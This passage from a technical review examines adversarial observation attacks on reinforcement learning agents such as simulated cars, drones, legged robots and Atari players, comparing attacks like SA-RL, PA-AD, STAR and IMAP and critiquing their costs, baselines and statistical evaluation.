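$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right].$$

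The maximum-reward attack can make an agent unsafe by increasing its reward. Any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must break the safety rules, because the best safe policy earns the most reward possible within them. For example, a car rewarded for speed can earn more by exceeding the speed limit. Someone who monitors only the reward may not notice anything wrong.

The victims were cars, drones and four-legged robots trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty on the cost during training. In the Run tasks, the agent had to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earned rewards for following a circle that extended beyond the safe area. Liu and colleagues compared their attacks with random noise, MAD and *adaptive MAD*, which applies MAD only when the victim's expected cost exceeds a threshold. These are the average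 costs per episode, from five victims per task and 50 episodes each:

| Task | Budget | No attack | Adaptive MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 1.3 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 4.6 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
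| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

The critic attacks caused far more violations than adaptive MAD in most tasks, although all of these attacks use gradients. In Car-Run, the maximum-reward attack also raised the average reward from 561 to 625. Drone-Circle was the exception. The critic attacks lowered its reward from 707 to 153 and 122, so the drone may have lost control before it could accumulate many violations.

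The critic attacks have the same weaknesses as MinQ. In three tasks, the maximum-reward attack caused clearly more cost than the attack designed to maximize cost. In Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack also lowered the average reward from 447 to 296, although an exact version could not have lowered the expected discounted reward. Poor value estimates are one possible cause. A safe victim rarely breaks the rules, so its ordinary episodes give the cost critic few violations to learn from.

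An attacker trained with the cost as its reward could learn from the violations it causes. The main comparison includes no such attacker, so we can't tell whether the critic attacks come close to the worst case.

The defence that Liu and colleagues proposed, which trains victims on the critic attacks, has the same gap. Those victims' costs under the critic attacks stayed below 14 in every task, while a policy trained with SA-PPO's smoothness penalty had a cost of 126 in Car-Circle under the maximum-cost attack. But the earlier Hopper policy trained on critic attacks also looked robust until SA-RL attacked it, and the new defence has not had a comparable test.

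### Learning when to attack

An attacker that may alter only a few observations can also learn when to attack. The *antagonist attack*, from the 2020 paper that introduced the critical point attack, uses a network that receives the state and outputs whether to attack and which action to induce in the victim. Its reward is the negative of the victim's, and it may attack only a fixed number of times per episode. A separate search finds the observation that triggers the chosen action.

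Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared their learned attacker with fixed timing rules at equal numbers of attacked steps, so that no attacker could win just by attacking more often. They report that the learned attacker needed fewer than five steps to succeed in four MuJoCo tasks. It learns both when to attack and which action to push the victim toward, so measuring the effect of timing alone would require giving every timing rule the same target actions.

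In the two-state example, perfect timing would lower the return under MinBest from 4.6 to 3.8. This closes only half of the gap to the worst case of 3.0, and the other half depends on direction.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point with a grid example. At one cell, the worst route for the victim requires an action that the victim wouldn't take and an untargeted attack wouldn't induce. Choosing when to attack can't help there, because the attacker can only leave the victim's action alone or replace it with another that doesn't follow that route.

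Adaptive MAD tests the effect of timing more cleanly because it differs from MAD only in when it attacks, though its timing follows a fixed rule. Plain MAD lowered the safe agents' rewards but often failed to raise their costs, and in Car-Circle it raised them less than random noise did. Liu and colleagues suggest that a slow or confused agent stays away from dangerous areas. Adaptive MAD, which attacks only near those areas, worked better, but in five of the six tasks it still caused far fewer violations than the critic attacks, which acted at every step.

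### Gradient attacks of 2025 and 2026

A group at the University of Hong Kong and other institutions published three further attacks in 2025. (None of the three papers comes from the group behind SA-RL.) Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, proposed *DAPGD*, which uses gradients alone. Many attacks from image classification compute a gradient from a single sampled action. DAPGD instead compares the victim's whole action distribution with and without the attack, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

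$$-\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, \pi(a \mid s)}\ da.$$

This is close to MAD. If both distributions are normal and have the same covariance $\Sigma$, the distance equals

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right),$$

and MAD maximizes the same expression apart from a constant factor. The factor doesn't affect the sign of the gradient, so from the same starting point both attacks would take the same steps. Policies for continuous actions often use noise that doesn't depend on the observation. If these victims did, any difference from MAD would have to come from the implementation or from chance.

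Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on simulated racing cars with a budget of 0.1 and seven gradient baselines. One baseline, TPGD, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and is therefore also close to MAD. The table compares the lowest average reward that each attack reached with 50 or 100 iterations:

| Task | Clean reward | TPGD | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
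| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

The paper reports that DAPGD reduced rewards by 18.67 percent more than the best baseline on average. That average combines gains of about 7, 5 and 45 percent, so most of it comes from the 45 percent gain on the Button task. None of the baselines was a learned attacker, so the results don't show how DAPGD compares with learned attacks.

The other two attacks do use reinforcement learning. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *STAR*, which trains a network to pick out the most important numbers in the observation. The change to the observation is

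$$\epsilon \left[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1-M(s))\right] \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s J\right).$$

The mask $M(s)$ contains a 1 for each number the network marks as important and a 0 for every other. With $\beta = 0.75$, for example, important numbers change by three quarters of the budget and the others by one quarter. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the attacker can learn which numbers matter over the whole episode.

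However, the gradient still sets the direction of every change, and it is computed only to move the victim's action away from the usual one. The mask can weaken a change but not reverse it, so STAR can carry out only part of a long-term plan, even though it has a long-term objective.

The theory behind STAR is less helpful than it looks. Both of its conditions for a successful attack depend on the sum

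$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \left[\pi(a \mid \hat{s}) - \pi(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $d(s)$ says how often the victim visits each state under attack. The action probabilities add up to one with or without an attack, so this sum is always zero. The paper's necessary condition for success then holds for every attack. Its sufficient condition holds only when the attack leaves the victim's action probabilities unchanged.

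The experimental evidence is stronger. Zhang and colleagues attacked two simulated four-legged robots, each with 34 observed numbers, and averaged the reward per step over 20 episodes. On Aliengo, STAR lowered the reward from 0.941 to 0.622. The best baseline, DI²-FGSM, which applies random transformations to the input before computing gradients, lowered it to 0.674. On ANYmal, STAR lowered the reward from 1.141 to 0.714, and DI²-FGSM lowered it to 0.782. STAR's lead over DI²-FGSM is about two standard errors on Aliengo and four on ANYmal.

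The Aliengo victim was unsteady even without an attack, with a reported fall rate of 0.464 percent of control steps, or about one fall every two seconds. Under STAR, it fell about once every 0.7 seconds.

*AGMR* uses the same formula as STAR but adjusts $\beta$ automatically. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, computed it from the average gradient sizes of the important and the other numbers:

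$$\beta = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{g}_{\text{important}}}{\bar{g}_{\text{important}} + \bar{g}_{\text{other}}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so $\beta$ can only range from 0.50 to about 0.73, although the paper says it approaches 1 when the important numbers dominate. The attack changes an important number at most 2.7 times as much as another one, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the mask has no effect.

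AGMR reached the lowest average reward for ANYmal on three kinds of terrain, but its leads are not statistically convincing. On flat ground, the reward per step was 0.623 under AGMR and 0.777 under DI²-FGSM, with standard deviations of 0.328 and 0.197 over ten episodes. That lead is about 1.3 standard errors, and the leads on hills and among obstacles are smaller. AGMR, DI²-FGSM and one other baseline each caused four falls on flat ground.

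The STAR and AGMR papers compare their attacks only with random noise and gradient attacks that look one step ahead. None of these baselines uses action values or a harmful target policy. Neither paper compares its attack with a learned attacker such as SA-RL or PA-AD.

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) designed attacks that are deliberately weaker than the worst case, because a victim in training may learn nothing if the attacks make its task impossible. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how much of the return lost to the worst attack must remain achievable. Suppose the best achievable return from some state and action is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a policy that has adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve a return of at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44.

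A learned value network estimates how large the change to the observation may be, and a separate method chooses its direction. Schott and colleagues report that training with intermediate values of $\alpha$ produced more robust policies than training with attacks of fixed or randomly chosen size. This result compares ways of training a victim, so it doesn't show whether the attacks do more damage to a fixed victim than a learned attacker would.

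RoAd-RL, a software library from June 2026, implements FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), PGD and JSMA, a gradient method that changes only the most influential inputs. Each attack is optimized for the current step only, without planning ahead. Testing with only these attacks could miss failures like that of the SA-PPO Ant policy, which withstood MAD but not PA-AD.

### Separating learning from planning

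The two-stage attack shows that an attacker can do well without practising on the victim, although the attacker still uses reinforcement learning to train the harmful policy. The clearest evidence that a long-term target helps a gradient attack comes from the Atari comparison, which holds the search method fixed and changes the target. The comparison with PA-AD on Ant suggests that practising on the victim can help further, but those scores come from separate papers and the attacks used different gradient searches.

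To separate the effects of learning and planning, researchers could train PA-AD's director twice with the same victim, budget and gradient search. One director would minimize the victim's total reward, as usual, and the other would minimize only the reward at the current step. Since both would learn, the difference in damage would measure how much planning ahead adds.

A second experiment could retrain Robust Sarsa's value network on episodes recorded under its own attack, adding the second round of policy iteration that the method leaves out. If Robust Sarsa then matched PA-AD, PA-AD's earlier advantage would have come mostly from better long-term values. Otherwise, PA-AD's director probably learned something else in training, such as which actions the victim will actually take.

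## What training an attacker costs and whether the comparisons were even

The published tables compare attacks by the damage they do but omit how much preparation each one needed. A fast gradient attack can start as soon as the attacker has the victim's network. SA-RL and PA-AD first need millions of training steps, and their scores on the robot tasks come from the best of many trained attackers.

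### Four kinds of cost

*Environment steps* are practice steps in the simulator or real environment. *Victim queries* are the times the attacker runs the victim to see what it does. *Gradient computations* are backward passes through the victim's network. *Tuning runs* repeat the whole preparation with different settings, such as learning rates, so the attacker can keep the best result.

An attack can use little of one resource and a lot of another. SA-RL needs a victim query for every environment step but no gradients. The two-stage attack trains its harmful policy without the victim, so it uses many environment steps but no victim queries until the attack begins. For a developer testing a policy in a simulator, the main constraint is probably computing time for the tuning runs. Someone probing a deployed system would more likely run out of victim queries or get caught.

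| Attack | Practice before the attack | Versions tried per victim | Gradients per attacked step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient step (MinBest) | None | 1 | 1 |
| Iterated MinBest, MinQ, MAD | None | 1 (4 momentum settings) | 10 to 30 |
| Snooping | 100 recorded episodes | 1 | Several, through the imitation |
| Robust Sarsa | Recorded episodes with rewards | 30 value functions | Several |
| SA-RL | About 2 million steps per attacker | 100 to 200 attackers | None |
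| PA-AD | About 2 million steps per attacker, with a gradient at each | 50 attackers | 1 (30 against robust Atari agents) |

The figures for Snooping and Robust Sarsa, and the number of SA-RL attackers, come from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 robot experiments. The other figures come from Sun and colleagues. Their iteration counts are from their Atari experiments, and they trained attackers on Ant for 5 million steps instead of 2 million.

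Snooping's 100 episodes contain at most 100,000 steps, a twentieth of one SA-RL training run. Robust Sarsa also needs little data, because it records the victim acting undisturbed, so one set of recordings could serve all 30 value functions. SA-RL attackers can't share data as easily, because each learns from the disturbances it causes, and PPO needs new episodes after every update. DDPG, which Russo and Proutiere used for their attacker, can reuse old transitions and may need fewer steps.

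Once the attack begins, SA-RL needs the least computation. It runs one forward pass per step, which takes about 6,300 multiplications for Walker2d, while PA-AD and the heuristics still compute gradients. The difference hardly matters for networks this small, but it would for a large victim that acts many times per second.

A learned attacker is also trained against a particular victim policy. If the developer retrains that policy, the attacker may need retraining too, whereas a gradient attack needs only the new parameters.

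### A full search for one victim

Sun and colleagues timed single training runs on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The table below multiplies their times by the number of attackers trained for each published score. It assumes that Zhang and colleagues' SA-RL runs were as long as Sun and colleagues' and that every run took the average time.

| Robot | Attack | Steps per run | Hours per run | Runs | Total steps | Total hours |
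|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | SA-RL | 2 million | 1.92 | 100–200 | 200–400 million | 192–384 |
| Walker2d | PA-AD | 2 million | 1.46 | 50 | 100 million | 73 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-RL | 2 million | 1.76 | 100–200 | 200–400 million | 176–352 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | 2 million | 1.40 | 50 | 100 million | 70 |
| Ant | SA-RL | 5 million | 4.88 | 100–200 | 500–1,000 million | 488–976 |
| Ant | PA-AD | 5 million | 3.76 | 50 | 250 million | 188 |

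The undefended Walker2d victim trained for 2 million steps, and finding its strongest SA-RL attacker took an estimated 100 to 200 times as many. For Ant, whose victim trained for 10 million steps, the estimate is 50 to 100 times as many.

These searches are practical only in simulation. At 0.008 seconds per step, 200 to 400 million steps would take a physical robot 19 to 37 days of continuous walking. Someone would also need to pick the robot up after every fall, and it would fall more often as the attacker improved.

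Testing the attackers takes steps beyond those used to train them. Testing each one for 50 episodes can take 50,000 steps, so testing 100 to 200 attackers takes up to 10 million, several times as many as the victim needed for training.

A PA-AD run takes 20 to 24 percent less time than an SA-RL run of the same length. The size of the observation made no visible difference to this saving, which is 23 percent on Ant and 24 percent on Walker2d, although Sun and colleagues expect it to be largest for robots with large observations and point to Ant. Ant's runs take longer mainly because they have two and a half times as many steps. Most of PA-AD's total saving comes from using fewer runs.

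The amount of training SA-RL requires may also explain why Zhang and colleagues ran it on only one of the 21 victims they trained for each method and robot. Attacking the other 20 would have meant training another 2,000 to 4,000 attackers per method and robot.

On Atari, one training run for an attacker took about as many frames as training the victim. Sun and colleagues trained DQN victims for 6 million frames and their attackers for 5 million. With A2C, they trained both for 10 million.

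### One working setting in 216

A single attacker may be weak even when trained with sensible settings, so a tester can't safely avoid most of this training. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d, varying the two learning rates, PPO's clipping threshold and a bonus for randomness in the attacker's outputs. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced the victim's average return to between 1,000 and 2,000. Under most of the others, the victim scored between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its clean return of 4,472.

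Random noise had lowered this victim's return to about 3,000, so most of the SA-RL attackers did less damage than an attack that needs no training. A tester who trained only one SA-RL attacker would probably have concluded that the walker was almost immune to attack.

PA-AD was much less sensitive to its settings than SA-RL. About 10 percent of its settings brought the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10 percent to between 1,000 and 2,000. A tester who tried ten random settings would have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one attacker that lowers the return below 2,000, compared with about 5 percent for SA-RL.

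Someone who tried 50 of the 216 SA-RL settings, the same as the number of PA-AD attackers, would have a 23 percent chance of including the one that worked. The chance rises to 46 percent with 100 settings and 93 percent with 200.

These chances come from one victim and one grid of settings. PA-AD's inventors chose the grid, and it may have suited PA-AD better. Zhang and colleagues searched a narrower range, from 0.3 to 3 times learning rates that had already worked for the victim or for an attacker in training, so a larger share of their attackers may have succeeded. Reinforcement learning also gives different results when the same settings are run twice, and the counts don't distinguish failures caused by poor settings from those caused by chance.

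Good settings for SA-RL seem hard to guess in advance. When Zhang and colleagues trained attackers alongside their ATLA victims, the learning rates they settled on for the attacker's policy varied by a factor of a thousand, from 0.00001 to 0.01.

This sensitivity weakens the evidence against SA-RL on Atari. Sun and colleagues used the same learning rates for SA-RL and PA-AD, one for attacking DQN agents and one for attacking A2C agents. If SA-RL is as sensitive on Atari as on Walker2d, poor settings could partly explain its failure against all 13 victims. Another possible reason is that random changes to an image have little effect. Searching over SA-RL's settings on one or two games would help tell these explanations apart.

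### Picking the lowest of 200 scores

For each victim, Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest average return among all the trained attackers. Each average covers 50 episodes, so it depends partly on chance. If they used the same 50 episodes to choose that attacker and to report its score, the reported damage will tend to be too high.

To see how large this effect could be, write the measured average for attacker $i$ as

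$$X_i = \mu_i + e_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average over infinitely many episodes and $e_i$ is the error from using only 50. The typical size of $e_i$ is the standard error, which is the standard deviation between episodes divided by $\sqrt{50}$. Let $j$ be the attacker with the lowest measured average. Its error can't be lower than the lowest error in the whole group, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X_j - \mu_j] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_i e_i\right] = -c_n \times \text{standard error}.$$

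If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, $c_n$ is 2.51 for 100 attackers and 2.75 for 200. The exaggeration reaches this limit only if all the attackers are equally good, so that luck alone decides which one wins.

The standard deviation for the SA-PPO walker under SA-RL was 1,136, which gives a standard error of 161. The published score of 2,908 could therefore be too low by at most about 400 to 440 points on average. SA-RL's lead over the best heuristic was 760 points, so luck in the selection could account for more than half of it. For the SA-PPO hopper, the score could be too low by at most about 280 to 310 points on average, and SA-RL's lead was only 54, so Robust Sarsa may have been the stronger attack.

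Robust Sarsa's scores have the same problem to a lesser degree, because each is the lowest of 30, for which $c_n$ is 2.04. The next table applies the calculation to ten of the earlier comparisons, using Zhang and colleagues' published standard deviations. The best heuristic was Robust Sarsa unless the last column names another. A zero means there were no tuned versions of the attack to choose from.

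| Victim | SA-RL's lead | Largest exaggeration, SA-RL | Largest exaggeration, best heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, plain PPO | 158 | 3–4 | 69 |
| Walker2d, plain PPO | 250 | 183–200 | 189 |
| HalfCheetah, plain PPO | 1,149 | 77–85 | 219 |
| Ant, plain PPO | 1,140 | 155–169 | 66 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 54 | 280–307 | 12 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 760 | 403–441 | 0 (MAD) |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 255 | 8–9 | 6 |
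| Ant, SA-PPO | 901 | 396–434 | 507 |
| Hopper, strongest ATLA | 301 | 284–311 | 0 (critic attack) |
| Ant, strongest ATLA | 371 | 36–39 | 43 |

Selection could explain SA-RL's whole lead on the SA-PPO hopper and nearly all of it on the ATLA hopper, but not its leads of more than 1,000 points on the undefended cheetah and ant. On the undefended hopper, correcting both scores for selection could increase SA-RL's lead, because the Robust Sarsa score is noisier.

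PA-AD's largest leads are also too large for the exaggeration to explain. With 50 attackers, $c_n$ is 2.25, so the exaggeration is at most about 290 points for the SA-PPO ant, where PA-AD leads by 4,708, and at most about 50 points for the SA-PPO walker, where it leads by 2,626.

The true exaggeration is probably smaller than these limits in most cases. If one attacker is far better than the rest, luck has little effect on which one wins, so the winner's score is hardly biased. That seems to have happened in the 216-setting study, where only one SA-RL attacker came near the published score. Testing every attacker from the same starting positions would also reduce the bias, because a lucky set of episodes would then help them all. But some attackers may have had noisier scores than the winner, which would raise the limit.

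Zhang and colleagues don't mention testing the winning attacker again on new episodes. Such a test would remove the bias and take at most 50,000 steps, about 0.025 percent of a 200-million-step search. Their code is public, so a team that repeats the search could include this test.

### Searching hard on purpose

Zhang and colleagues defend the large search by arguing that the strongest attacker determines how robust a policy is. If one attacker out of 200 makes a walker fall, the failure of the other 199 doesn't make the walker safer. A real attacker might also be willing to run a long search, or might happen to find a strong attack early.

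This is a good argument for training many attackers, but it doesn't justify selecting the best one and reporting its results on the same episodes. A tester can train as many attackers as resources allow and still measure the selected attacker fairly by running it on new episodes.

The argument also supports searching just as hard with heuristic attacks. In the robot comparisons, Robust Sarsa got 30 tries and MAD got one, while SA-RL got 100 to 200. A tester could train more value functions for Robust Sarsa, start the gradient search from several random points, or choose among several objectives at each step of training or for each victim. Fifty PA-AD attackers compute about 100 million gradients during training on Walker2d, whereas running a ten-step gradient attack on 50 full episodes takes only 500,000.

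More gradient steps alone would probably not close the gap. Going from 10 to 50 steps did not lower the scores of the SA-DQN agents with convex relaxation, and a more thorough MAD search would still maximize the change in the action rather than the harm it causes. More value functions might help Robust Sarsa more than extra steps would, because they would change the attack's objective.

SA-RL may have been at a disadvantage in one part of Sun and colleagues' comparison. Most of its scores apparently come from the 2021 search of 100 to 200 attackers, but that search didn't cover the PA-ATLA victims, which were new. Sun and colleagues describe SA-RL's settings as the best ones for ordinary PPO, which suggests they ran a much smaller search for these victims. If so, a full search might have found stronger SA-RL attackers and made the PA-ATLA victims look less robust.

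PA-AD beat SA-RL on most victims with fewer tries, so its advantage is harder to attribute to tuning. But PA-AD also had access to the victim's gradients, so we can't use this comparison to decide which attack a black-box attacker should choose.

### What theory says about the number of steps

McMahan and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for learning a worst attack. The bound is useful in a grid world, where the size of the environment is the number of cells, but it means very little for a robot. Rounding each of Walker2d's 17 observed numbers to one of ten values would still give $10^{17}$ possible observations, and a training run of 2 million steps could visit at most 2 million of them.

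A second result by McMahan and colleagues applies to *linear* environments, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of a fixed list of known features. The number of samples needed depends on the length of that list rather than on the number of states. The victim's policy must also be linear in the same sense.

The difficulty is that an attack combines the two. In the decision problem that SA-RL solves, the probability of the next state multiplies the victim's policy by the environment's transition probabilities. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so methods for linear problems no longer apply. The four-stage time step that McMahan and colleagues use avoids the product. The victim's policy appears in one stage and the environment's probabilities in another, so every stage stays linear. If the policy needs $d(\pi)$ features and the environment needs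 $d(M)$, the attacker's problem needs at most

$$\max\{d(\pi),\, d(M)\} + 1.$$

Splitting each time step into four stages lengthens the attacker's planning horizon. Each stage gets a discount factor of $\gamma^{1/4}$ to keep the discount per time step the same. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factor per stage is about 0.9975, so the attacker effectively plans over 400 stages instead of 100 steps.

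Neither result gives a useful estimate of how many steps an attacker needs against the neural-network victims in the robot tasks and Atari games. The paper's experiments use a 10 × 10 grid. For larger tasks, the only guide is earlier training runs.

### Getting more out of each practice step

PA-AD uses the victim's gradients to reduce the amount of training the attacker needs. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce it for attackers without access to those gradients. They argue that SA-RL wastes steps because it explores only by adding random noise to its outputs. Their method, *IMAP* (intrinsically motivated adversarial policy), gives the attacker a bonus reward for exploring more systematically.

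There are four versions of the bonus:

- *State coverage* rewards the attacker for driving the victim into a wide range of situations.
- *Policy coverage* does the same but counts every situation seen since training began, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones.
- *Risk* rewards the attacker for bringing the victim close to a chosen bad state. Zheng and colleagues used the starting state, because a robot that stays there has failed to make progress.
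- *Divergence* rewards the attacker for behaving differently from its own earlier versions.

State coverage works by maximizing the entropy of $d(s)$, which describes how often the victim visits each state under attack. The entropy is $-\sum_s d(s) \ln d(s)$, and its derivative with respect to $d(s)$ is $-\ln d(s) - 1$, so rare states earn a larger bonus. To estimate $d(s)$ for a robot, the program measures the distance from $s$ to its $K$-th nearest neighbour $s^*$ among recently visited states and takes the inverse. The bonus is then

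$$r_I(s) \approx \ln \|s - s^*\| - 1.$$

A posture at distance 2 from its neighbour gets a bonus about 1.4 larger than one at distance 0.5. This bonus could help with the problem SA-RL had in Mountain Car, where the reward was the same at every step until the car escaped, because the bonus changes from step to step even when the victim's reward doesn't.

A bonus can also distract the attacker, which may go on collecting unusual postures without making the robot fall. IMAP therefore multiplies the bonus by a weight $\tau$ that it adjusts after each update:

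$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\left[J_{k+1} - J_k\right],$$

where $J$ is the attacker's success without the bonus and $\lambda$ starts at 0 and can't go below it. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and an update raises the victim's success rate from 70 to 80 percent. The attacker's $J$ falls by 0.1, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.5 and the weight drops from 1 to 0.67. If the attack improves again, the bonus regains some of its weight.

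Zheng and colleagues report that IMAP did better than SA-RL on 13 tasks in which a single agent runs, navigates or moves a robot arm. On four of these tasks, IMAP lowered the performance of robust WocaR policies by 34 to 54 percent. Their image sequence shows a WocaR walker that keeps its body low. SA-RL fails to slow it or make it fall, while IMAP makes it lean forward and fall.

IMAP and SA-RL were trained with the same reward and budget, so the comparison was even in that respect. But the reward differed from the one in the original SA-RL experiments. Zheng and colleagues assumed that an outsider can't see the victim's training reward, so they replaced it with a simple signal for whether the victim succeeds, for example by running far enough. That signal gives SA-RL less to learn from than a reward that changes with every small loss of speed. Developers who test their own policies can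 use the full reward, so IMAP's advantage may be smaller for them.

Zheng and colleagues left out MAD and Robust Sarsa because SA-RL had done better in the 2021 tests. SA-RL was stronger on average, but Robust Sarsa did more damage to several ATLA policies, so it would have been a useful baseline against robust victims. They also left out PA-AD because it needs access to the victim's network.

IMAP also requires more tuning. Zheng and colleagues found that a defence that withstands one version of its bonus can fail against another. A careful tester would have to train attackers with all four versions, and training the extra attackers could cancel out the savings in training steps per attacker.

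Cheaper attackers would help with defence as well, since ATLA and PA-ATLA train one alongside the victim. Sun and colleagues repeated both with shorter training, 2 million steps instead of 5 million on three robots and 5 million instead of 10 million on Ant. These are the returns under each learned attack:

| Robot | ATLA, under SA-RL | PA-ATLA, under SA-RL | ATLA, under PA-AD | PA-ATLA, under PA-AD |
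|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,172 | 1,119 | 477 | 1,024 |
| Walker2d | 2,170 | 2,332 | 516 | 1,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,493 | 3,329 | 856 | 1,670 |
| Ant | 2,208 | 2,685 | −18 | 2,403 |

After full training, ATLA scored higher than PA-ATLA under SA-RL on all four robots. With the shorter training, PA-ATLA scored higher under SA-RL on Walker2d and Ant, even though SA-RL is the attack ATLA trains against. One likely reason is that PA-AD learns faster at first, so the victim trains against a strong attack early in a short run.
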